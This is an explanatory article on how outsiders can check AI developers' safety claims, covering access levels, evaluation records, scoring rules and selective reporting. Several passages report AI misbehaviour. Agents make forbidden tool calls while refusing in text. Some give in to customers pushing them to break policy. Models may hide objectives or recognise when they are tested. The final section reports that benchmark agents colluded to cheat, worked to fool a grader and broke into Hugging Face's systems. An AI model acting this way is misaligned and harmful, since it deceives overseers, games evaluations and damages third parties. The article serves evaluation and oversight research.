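# Public access levels and how they let outsiders verify AI safety claims

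## Safety claims and the access outsiders have to check them

Companies that build large AI models publish claims about how safe those models are. Most of these claims appear in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests and their results. Researchers, journalists, customers and regulators outside the company can check the claims only with the material and access they can get. Two kinds of public access matter most, and a reviewer may have one without the other. Published test records let reviewers examine tests that somebody has already run. With live access, they can also run new tests by sending inputs of their choice to a running model and seeing what it returns.

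A safety claim is a statement that a named model, in a stated configuration, does or does not behave in some way that bears on harm. Much of a system card consists of other material. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used software to extract 178 candidate sentences on self-harm, violence and bias from the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three annotators rejected 122 of them, including plans, advice to users, and descriptions of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) with no result attached. They judged 29 of the remaining 56 claims testable by someone who can only type prompts into the model. Most of the other 27, nearly half of the claims, concerned internal behaviour or a testing process that an outsider cannot repeat.

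### What a claim consists of

The example from here on is an invented claim that, with safeguards on, a model gives harmful help on fewer than 1% of requests in a stated category. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop harmful use, such as refusal training and filters. The claim has five parts: a model version, a configuration, a behaviour, a population of inputs and a threshold. Any of them can be too vague to check.

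*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that "the model" is too vague a term for a safety claim, because a public model name leads to a service whose makeup the provider changes on its own schedule. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became noticeably more agreeable after a training update, and the company withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o just before the update could not know whether their findings still applied. The paper therefore divides a safety claim into two assertions. The first is that some configuration had the property when it was tested, and the second is that people who use the system under that name now reach the same configuration. Even if the first is true, it is of no use to a reader who cannot establish the second.

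The configuration is everything that affects behaviour besides the version: the filters, the tools the model can use, the sampling settings, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction an operator places before the user's text. Changing the configuration alone can change the result. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the same model used through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt. A month earlier, Anthropic had released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards on, and Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average,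 a different model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a harm rate measured for Fable 5 partly reflects Opus 4.8's behaviour.

To test a claim about a model's behaviour, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful help and what observation would count against the claim. According to one of the system-card sentences that Moshood and colleagues examined, models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so a reviewer who gets the model to comply has confirmed that sentence.

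Even careful testers have trouble determining which inputs a safety claim covers. The Opus 4.8 card, discussing a question-answering benchmark on bias, describes the model as over-cautious in a way that "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues found a request for slurs against Asian Americans that the model answered with a list five times out of five, and they counted this as a counterexample. They are right if the claim covers everything a user might type, but their result is irrelevant if it covers only the benchmark's questions. The claim is at fault because its wording permits either reading.

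A safety claim also depends on a threshold for what counts as safe enough. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls claims that measure safety against a comparator "marginal" and distinguishes them from absolute claims that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. A marginal claim can be true even if both models are unsafe. The example claim is better because it includes a number, but it gives no reason why 1% is low enough. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) is mainly concerned with that judgment. It reserves the term "frontier AI safety claim" for assertions that a model is safe enough or its risks adequately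 mitigated, and excludes benchmark figures that aren't used to support such an assertion. An outsider has to check first the figure and then the judgment that it is low enough.

### Four things to check

The simplest question about a published rate is whether it was calculated correctly. Anyone with the evaluation record and the reporting rule can check this by redoing the calculation. The evaluation record is the saved material from the test: prompts, outputs, tool calls, errors, settings and grades. The reporting rule defines how to turn that record into a score, including how to count runs that crashed or timed out.

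A developer can add up its test results correctly but have run the test differently from how it described it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper about models that recognise when they are being tested, lists details that an auditable report must give, including the model endpoint and version, the date of access, the sampling settings, the tools, the number of queries allowed and the cases excluded. These details are meant to guard against silent model updates, hidden changes to the surrounding software and selective reporting. But a developer can report them wrongly, so a reviewer needs evidence besides the developer's description to know that the test ran as described.

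A reviewer may also want to know whether the result holds on inputs the developer never tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of the test.

Last, the test may not support the conclusion somebody draws from it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, proposes asking what the developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. Its worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have taken it as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning,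 and it provides very little evidence of general reasoning ability. The same mistake is easy to make with the example claim. A low rate of harmful help on single messages in one category does not establish that people cannot get harmful help over a long conversation, let alone that the model is safe.

Tests of this sort may be unable to establish some conclusions. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, give the example of the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so a clean record cannot distinguish the two. They call a claim "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support it, though a fragile claim may well be true.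 They also accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties, such as whether a model has some capability. The example claim is about a rate of visible behaviour, which is the kind of claim that testing can address.

### From a headline score to the model's internals

How much a reviewer can do about any of these doubts depends on their level of access. The lowest level is a headline score published in an announcement or a system card. A reviewer who has only "fewer than 1%" can ask which version and category the figure covers, how many requests were tested and who graded the answers, but depends on the company to reply. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough to tell whether the company softened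 or withheld negative findings.

An evidence dashboard is a public page that gathers evaluation results and summarises them as scores, grades or charts. A reviewer can see each result alongside others and ask whether the model does worse in a related category, whether the previous version did better, and whether the tests behind two figures are similar enough to compare. If the page offers only summaries, the reviewer cannot see how each one was calculated.

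A reviewer who has the evaluation record can check individual cases. The record's transcripts each show one run from start to finish, so a second grader can judge whether an answer marked "harmless" really was. The reviewer can also check whether the requests belong to the stated category and what happened to runs that ended in an error. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that checking a refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts requires the prompts, the grading protocol, the scoring rubric and a version identifier. They say that usually the prompts are withheld, the instructions to graders are missing and no reason is given for the threshold.

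Ordinary users have live access with safeguards on. A reviewer with this access writes new requests in the category and counts the harmful answers, using the same configuration that the claim names. But the test covers the product as a whole. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the difficulty this caused for outside testers of Fable 5. Vals AI received refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the substitute answers from Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure, while Artificial Analysis published blended scores. On a third test, Agents' Last Exam, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log event but not in the response. A reviewer of the example claim would have to ask which model gave each harmless answer, and whether a filter or the model's training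 had prevented the harmful ones.

To find out how much of the low rate of harmful answers depends on the safeguards, the reviewer needs live access with adjustable settings or with safeguards off. That can mean replacing the system prompt, disabling the filters, or querying a "helpful-only" variant that was never trained to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that a released model's safeguards can hide the upper limit of its capabilities, and that variants without those safeguards let evaluators estimate it. Harmful answers from such a variant do not contradict the example claim, which covers only the model with safeguards on, but they show the reviewer how much harm would follow if someone defeated the safeguards.

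The last level is access to a model's internals: its weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. A reviewer who can inspect both can investigate why the rate is low. The model may refuse such requests generally, or it may refuse because it detects that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

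These levels run from the most distant access to the closest, but a reviewer at one level does not automatically have the levels before it, so someone with live access may never see the developer's records. Other authors classify access differently. Seth and Sankarapu place documentation above behavioural access, and Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to examine it as three separate quantities. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week to examine it.

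### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The literature more often sorts access to the model into three types. Black-box access lets a reviewer see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities (how likely the model rated each possible next fragment of text) or the reasoning text the model writes before answering. White-box access lets a reviewer see weights and activations. None of the three terms strictly applies to a headline score, a dashboard or a saved record, because these give no access to the running model.

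The term "grey-box" has no settled definition, so readers of an evaluation report should check how the report defines it. Brundage and colleagues count access to reasoning text as grey-box, but Charnock and colleagues list it under black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses grey-box to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool-call traces, but not its weights or training data. These labels also don't specify whether the safeguards are on. Charnock and colleagues class access to a helpful-only model as black-box because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs.

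In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", the controlled use of a model through an interface that limits misuse. In 2023 Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient between fully closed and fully open. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. Most later proposals, including several discussed here, start from that argument.

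### What anyone can get, and what only vetted evaluators get

Anyone can read system cards and dashboards, download the records a developer has published, and, usually for a fee, query a released model with its safeguards on. For models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's and Qwen's, anyone with enough hardware can also examine the internals. For the leading closed models, companies share the variants without safeguards, the internals and most unpublished records only with outsiders they choose, if they share them at all.

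*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns black-box access to external researchers and users, grey-box access to trusted third-party auditors, grey- or white-box access to regulators, and white-box access to the company's own teams. As a description of typical practice, this seems to overstate outsiders' access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, and grey- and white-box access remained highly limited.

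That has begun to change for a few organisations. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, NPR reported. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says it does not simply publish the material because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that such arrangements focus on verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims.

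When the public can't check a safety evaluation itself, it has to trust the people who reached the conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. Vetted customers, by contrast, get a less restricted model for their own work, and this access does not oblige them to publish anything about it. For example, OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities at first to a group of testers, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected defenders.

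Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a claim should depend on who can check it. A claim that anyone can rerun gets full empirical weight. If only approved reviewers can see the evidence in confidence, the support is strong but qualified, and the authors must publish a summary of the methods, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers examined. If not even confidential review is possible, the claim may appear as context but cannot justify a release. Under this standard, the support for the "fewer than 1%" figure would be qualified, because only a vetted evaluator has read the requests behind it.

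## What can be recomputed from published evaluation records

Outsiders who have the evaluation record behind a figure such as "fewer than 1%" can redo the calculation and check how much the figure depends on choices made between running the test and reporting the result. System cards seldom mention these choices.

### From a run to a score

Many safety tests now involve an agent, a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. A run begins when the test software gives the agent a task. The agent then writes text, calls tools and receives results until it submits an answer, reaches a limit or crashes. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, call the record of one run a "rollout". A rollout typically includes the starting setup, what the model received, what it did, the state of its environment after each step, the timing and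 how the run ended.

Each analysis uses only the fields of an evaluation record that are relevant to its question, a selection that Masters and colleagues call a "view". The view for a leaderboard may contain only the agent's final answer and the correct one, while the view for a safety test may contain the tool calls and any sign of a refusal. The reporting rule then grades each run and combines the grades into one number.

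Suppose a developer tests an agent on 200 harmful requests. The agent does something unsafe in 12 runs, behaves safely in 168 and crashes in 20. If the developer counts crashes as safe because nothing harmful happened, the unsafe rate is 12 out of 200, or 6.0%. Leaving out the crashed runs makes it 12 out of 180, or 6.7%. If the developer counts crashes as unsafe because nobody knows what the agent would have done next, the rate is 32 out of 200, or 16%.

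The arithmetic is correct each time. If all 20 crashed runs had finished, the rate would have been between the lowest figure, 6.0%, and the highest, 16%. The 6.7% figure is a good estimate only if the crashed runs would have been unsafe about as often as the others. That is doubtful if long runs are more likely to crash, since they also give the agent more chances to do harm.

The rule for counting crashes can also determine which of two agents looks safer. A second agent with 14 unsafe runs and no crashes scores 7.0% whichever rule the developer uses. It looks slightly worse than the first agent if crashes count as safe or are excluded, and much better if they count as unsafe. Readers can work this out from the counts of safe, unsafe and crashed runs, without opening a transcript, but not from "6.0%" and "7.0%" alone.

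### What a bare score leaves out

Masters and colleagues distinguish two problems with publishing only a score. In a recording failure, the evaluator scores the runs once and does not keep them, so nobody can regrade them or check them for anything else. In a reporting failure, the evaluator does not state the view and the reporting rule, so nobody can tell whether two scores differ because the agents behaved differently or because the teams counted differently. Stating the rule clearly does not fix a recording failure, since readers still have no runs to apply it to.

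In an older case, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when researchers used Berkeley's evaluation code, and 48.8 when they used another popular program. The model's weights were identical, but the two programs used different prompt templates and extracted answers differently. The different prompts may well have led the model to give different answers, so some of the 14.9-point gap may be a real difference in behaviour. Outsiders can't tell how much because neither program came with the prompts, outputs and grading inputs they would need to recompute the score.

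### Rollout cards

As a remedy, Masters and colleagues proposed in May 2026 publishing each score with a package they call a rollout card. Its core is the record of the runs, in files that anyone can read without the original test software. The log of changes keeps every old entry and adds corrections as new ones. It also records runs that crash.

The card also has a registry of the reporting rules applied to the record, with each rule's code or version and its settings. Each rule has a "drops manifest", which lists the fields and rows the rule read, the runs it filtered out and the details it merged. In the example above, the manifest would show the 20 crashed runs and what the developer did with them. Software can compile part of this list by logging which fields a scoring script opens. Whoever writes a custom rule has to declare other losses of information, such as when a score ignores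 the order of events.

A publisher who withholds material for reasons such as privacy or licensing has to state what is missing and why. The publisher also has to say whether the remainder is a full trace, a redacted one, one open only to approved readers, or just metadata. This makes omissions visible if the publisher is honest. Masters and colleagues accept that the cards do not prevent selective reporting, and somebody could attach a properly completed card to cherry-picked or altered runs.

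The reasons for dropping runs matter as much as the number. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, built a similar check into their test software. It accepted 930 rows of results as evidence and excluded 1,184, more than half. This high share does not by itself indicate a problem, because the excluded rows include trial runs, diagnostics and built-in examples that were never meant to support a claim.

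### How evaluation software treats failed runs

To find out whether existing software already reports such things, Masters and colleagues audited 50 public code repositories that produce benchmark scores, training metrics or leaderboard ranks. They fixed on one version of each in April 2026 and read the code that deals with failed generations, unreadable answers, broken environments and interrupted runs. By default, none of the 50 showed how many runs had failed, errored or been skipped beside the headline score. In their summary, 11 absorb failures into the score, 31 drop them without a visible count, and 9 log them somewhere else. (These add up to 51 because one repository handles two groups of tests differently.)

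FastChat, the code behind the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, uses a model to judge each answer and then searches the judge's reply for a rating. If it can't find one, it stores a rating of −1 and later leaves that answer out of the average. If one model's answers produce unreadable verdicts more often than another's, the ranking could change, and a reader of the ranking couldn't tell. SWE-agent, which has models repair software, removes some crashed or prematurely stopped runs from the file it submits for grading, so the total used in grading is smaller.

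The 11–31–9 split is only approximate. FastChat is in the group meant to absorb failures, but it drops unreadable ratings, and a coding tool called aider is in the group meant to drop failures, but it counts crashed runs as failed attempts. The finding that none of the 50 reports failures beside the score is more solid, though it covers only a hand-picked sample and what the software reports by default. Researchers can add the missing counts themselves. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) does so for a safety test of six models. It started with 18,144 rows, removed 648 duplicates and 76 errors, and analysed the remaining 17,420. The 76 errors could not move an overall rate by even half a point, but 40 of them fell among the 756 runs of one combination of model and prompt, enough to shift that result by about five points.

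Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies in which two evaluation programs or conventions give different figures for what should be comparable work. Of these, 22 concern task success, 9 concern costs or token counts, and 6 concern timing. The list is weaker evidence about reporting rules than its length suggests, because Masters and colleagues classify only five cases as scoring the same output twice. Four of those are about tokens or money. In one, two ways of counting stored text give 260,421 and 130,213 tokens for a single request. The fifth compares two agent programs built on GPT-4o, which actually submitted different answers. The largest gap on the list, up to 24.6 points, came from rewording the prompt, which changes the model's input as well as how results are counted.

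### Regrading the same outputs

A better test keeps the outputs fixed and changes only the rule. Masters and colleagues did this with public archives from six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Change in the reporting rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Different code for running the tests or extracting answers | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Different code for extracting answers | 1.0 point |
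| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed matching rules or a model as judge | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Missing answers count as failures or drop out | Gap between two agents falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Check the final database or the agent's tool calls | 16.9 points; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | "Pass" means beating the median or winning gold | Pass rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% |

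The 20.9-point drop on MLE-Bench is the largest but perhaps the least troubling. Winning a gold medal is harder than beating the median entrant, and the two figures mislead only if somebody publishes both as "the pass rate". The reversal on τ-bench is more worrying because either grader could seem like a reasonable measure of whether the agent did its job. One checks whether the database ended up in the right state. The other compares the agent's tool calls with an expected set or sequence, so an agent that reaches the right result in a different way can fail.

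SWE-bench is the closest match to the invented example with crashes. One agent submitted nothing on 50 of 500 tasks and the other on 4, so leaving out the missing answers helps the first agent more. The rule accounts for 2.3 points of the gap, but the same agent wins either way. Masters and colleagues conclude that scores become more sensitive to reporting rules as tests become more complex. The six benchmarks, chosen because their archives allowed regrading, suggest this but hardly establish it. None is a safety test, but agent safety tests involve the same choices about how to treat broken runs and which part of a run to grade.

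### Asking new questions of old runs

Outsiders can also use published records to answer questions that the original evaluators didn't ask, or asked but left out of their headline results. Cartagena and Teixeira gave models tools that could fetch sensitive data, such as patient records, and prompted them to misuse these tools. They scored the final text of each run separately from the tool calls, and counted the text as safe if it contained a refusal and no planted personal data. Using the published results, Masters and colleagues found that 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text (20.6%) came from runs in which the model had made a forbidden tool call.

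Cartagena and Teixeira built their benchmark to measure this combination of a text refusal and a forbidden call, and they reported it for each model and type of prompt. Masters and colleagues therefore overstate the novelty of their analysis. Only their pooled figure is new, and it is less informative than the separate ones. The share of text refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added safety instructions to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 with instructions to use its tools freely.

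The 20.6% also needs care for other reasons. The tools were mock-ups, so the figure counts attempts, and no real data leaked. In a third of the planned runs, software blocked forbidden calls and notified the model, so a later "I cannot provide this" may reflect the block rather than a refusal. The order of events in a full transcript would help settle this, but the card that Masters and colleagues released for this dataset contains labels rather than complete runs, so readers cannot check that order from the card.

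Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, had full logs and got further. They studied 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer while following a written company policy. The usual score, pass^5, estimates the chance that an agent would succeed on all five of five attempts at a task. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They gave model judges the prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the agent deserved to pass. They then checked each task by hand.

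Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty half, so most of those tasks were nearly impossible to pass. However, the search began with tasks that agents failed and would have been less likely to catch mistakes that made a task too easy, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

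The same logs yielded a result more relevant to safety. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy, and Kirgis and colleagues counted how often it gave in by granting an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. This difference would matter to a company choosing between them for customer service, but the published score did not show it.

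One objection to using a model judge to read logs is that the judge also makes mistakes, so grading remains unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one specified behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task, and they ask evaluators to test the judge against human labels on logs that weren't used to write its instructions. Their reply seems right for behaviour that is easy to recognise, such as an improper refund, but it is less reassuring for something like an intention to deceive, where human labellers may disagree too.

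### Why live access is no substitute

A reviewer with live access can send a model the same prompts that the developer used, but this produces new runs. If the new unsafe rate is 9% and the published one was 6%, the cause could be chance, a different setting or a changed model. To check whether the developer counted the original runs correctly, the reviewer needs the records of those runs. Reruns of commercial models are especially hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers replace the weights behind an unchanged endpoint without notice, and that services reselling access may supply differently compressed versions of a model under the same name.

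Saved runs also spare later researchers the cost of repeating them. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing test because they expected that test alone to cost about $20,000. The saving can also be small. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 for their whole experiment, which consisted of short exchanges. Records save the most money when an agent works for a long time on each task, and tests of the most worrying capabilities are likely to need such long tasks.

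A record also remains available after a model is withdrawn. For example, an outsider who wants to study the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o today depends on conversations that people happened to save before OpenAI withdrew it. But a record can't show how the model would have answered a prompt that nobody sent.

### What evaluators publish now

Keeping records has become easy. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log for every task it evaluates, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. It can store logs in a compact binary format or in JSON, a common text format, and UK AISI's *inspect log* describes commands that read both the same way. Readers can use the viewer described in UK AISI's *Log Viewer* to open a single test case and read its messages and scoring decision. Inspect also came close to passing the audit by Masters and colleagues.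 It alerts the evaluator to errors by default, but with a commonly used option that lets a test continue past errors, it doesn't report how many of each type occurred.

AISI increasingly supplements pass rates with close reading of transcripts, as it explains in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Tools such as Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, use language models to search thousands of transcripts for a behaviour that the user describes.

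Publishing the logs is less common than keeping them. One of the fullest releases is from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which Kapoor and colleagues published every log from their runs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Using Docent to read the logs, they found eight cases in which an agent on a web-research benchmark had come across the official answers online, and others in which an agent booked a flight with the wrong credit card. They also discovered that a ready-made agent for τ-bench had real test questions among its worked examples, so they had to discard the results of runs they had already paid for. Several software benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have also begun to release logs with their leaderboards.

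Published evaluation records come mostly from capability tests run by academics and benchmark makers. Kirgis and colleagues complain that companies releasing a model ask the public to trust their benchmark results without evidence, and they want companies to release logs by default. They expect companies to object that future models could learn the answers from published logs, or that the logs contain trade secrets or private data. They propose removing identifying details and restricting some transcripts to independent evaluators. Those evaluators could then check the scores that depend on restricted transcripts, but the public could not. A public archive also needs protection from attackers, and METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had systematically probed its systems.

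### Evaluation Cards

Most published results still come without logs, so a reader must often first find out what is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool for this, released in June 2026. The tool combines descriptions of benchmarks, data about evaluation runs and facts about models, and covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The run data come from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and repository for results. The EvalEval Coalition's guide *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a score on a model's page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with a link to the full record.

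The tool traces each score to the exact measurement behind it. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to accuracy on a 500-question version of the test, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. For each result or benchmark, it also shows whether the settings needed for a rerun are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree. Specialists can see the missing fields by name, while the default page for other readers gives the same facts in plain language. Reuel and colleagues decided against grades or pass marks because they wanted to show gaps in reporting without enforcing a standard.

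Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, 96.5% lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The required settings are the sampling temperature, the maximum output length and, for agents, the evaluation plan and limits. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders' reports supplied 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may be in a paper or system card that the tool's import software did not capture, so these figures measure how much is available in usable form rather than how much was disclosed.

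Independent confirmation is rare too, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Among 181 groups of results from several organisations reporting the same measure, 51.9% differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues apply that threshold to every benchmark without allowing for chance, so some of the disagreements on small tests may be due to chance. On larger tests, a reader would want to know whether the model, the settings or the reporting rule had changed. The card can list any differences in settings that the reporters disclosed. Checking whether failed runs explain the remaining disagreements still requires the runs, or at least a count of them.

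## Selection, gaps and tampering in evaluation records

A reviewer who recomputes a score from an evaluation record has to assume that the record contains all the relevant runs and shows them as they happened. This assumption can be wrong even if every file opens and the totals add up. The developer may have published only the runs that went well, the logging software may have missed some activity, or someone may have altered the record afterwards.

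### Publishing only the good runs

Selective disclosure means publishing some true results and withholding others. Because nothing is forged, a reviewer who checks each published run will find nothing wrong with it. In the example claim, the model gives harmful help on fewer than 1% of requests. Suppose the true rate is 2%. If the developer tests the model on a batch of 100 requests, the result is below 1% only if every answer is harmless. Each answer has a 98% chance of being harmless, so if the requests are independent, the chance of this is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

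Each batch of 100 answers has about an 87% chance of containing at least one harmful answer, so a developer who runs one batch and publishes whatever happens will usually report a result that contradicts the claim. A developer who runs ten batches can publish only a clean one. The chance that all ten contain a harmful answer is 0.867^10, or about 24%, which leaves about a 76% chance of at least one clean batch. With twenty batches, that chance rises to about 94%. Over ten batches, the developer would expect to see about 20 harmful answers in 1,000, which is a good estimate of the true rate, while the public sees none in 100.

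A reader needs to know how many batches the developer ran to interpret a clean one. If the developer ran only one batch of 100 and it was clean, the reader can rule out a harm rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate a batch would be clean less than one time in twenty. If the clean batch was the best of ten, the reader can rule out only rates above about 5% with the same confidence. Neither result is enough to support the example claim. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more would take about 300 harmless answers in a row, with no earlier attempts discarded.

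Larger batches make it harder to get a low score by luck. If each batch had 1,000 requests, a model with a true rate of 2% would score below 1% only about once in 200 batches, and a developer who ran ten would have less than a 5% chance of getting such a score. But developers can also vary the system prompt, the wording of the requests or the grader, all of which can really change the result, and publish only the most favourable combination. Larger batches don't prevent this. The formula also assumes that requests are independent. If many are near-copies, harmful answers come in clusters, and clean batches are more common than the formula predicts.

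A team can select a result without intending to deceive anyone, for example by fixing a bug, rerunning the test, and stopping when the result looks right.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Outsiders rarely see the results that a company withholds, but researchers have documented such withholding on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were main beneficiaries during the period studied.

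The Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength and predicts how often one will beat another from the difference between their strengths. The method assumes an unbiased sample of results, and companies that submit only their best score violate that assumption. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival.

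Some of that advantage may be deserved, because if one of the ten variants is better and the company releases it, the higher score partly reflects a better product. The researchers therefore also submitted several private variants of their own to the real site. They found that even a few variants led to large gains, and that a company could gain an advantage even with identical or nearly identical variants. These experiments are more convincing than the simulation, because any gain from choosing between identical models must be luck.

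The Arena measures popularity rather than safety, but the arithmetic of selection is the same for both. Selection is harder to detect in safety tests because a developer that runs its own may be the only party that knows how many there were, whereas all the Arena's results passed through a single operator outside the companies.

### Declared tests, run counts and random samples

A developer can make selective reporting harder by declaring a test in advance, including the model version, the number of requests, the reporting rule and when it will stop. It then can't run ten batches under that declaration and publish only one. But it could still try many sets of requests in private and declare only the set on which the model did well. A declaration is more useful if someone outside the company chooses the requests afterwards, because a lucky result on one set doesn't carry over to a new one.

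If a developer publishes the number of runs, readers can correct for selection themselves, for example by distinguishing one clean batch from the best of ten. But readers have to trust the number, and the developer decides what counts as a run. Developers can legitimately leave out trial and debugging runs, as Zhong and colleagues did in their benchmarking suite, but they could also relabel a bad batch as a trial.

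Another remedy is to let the reviewer draw the sample. Suppose the developer keeps all ten batches in one archive, with 20 harmful answers among the 1,000 runs, and the reviewer picks 100 runs at random. The chance of finding at least one harmful answer is about 88%. This works only if the archive is complete, because if the developer removes the 20 harmful runs first, every sample will be clean. A published fingerprint (hash) of the archive would let the reviewer detect changes made after the draw, but not runs that the developer left out before creating it. To find those, the reviewer needs a second record of the same activity that the developer did not select, such as server logs or bills for computing time.

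### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI then gave outsiders an unusual opportunity by agreeing to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked almost entirely from recordings, so their investigation is a good test of how much outsiders can learn without running the model themselves.

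The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a stated vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to obtain a hidden string. The benchmark's makers estimate that this is impossible for roughly 30–40% of the targets. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had a cheat that would have earned full marks. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they kept working on ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

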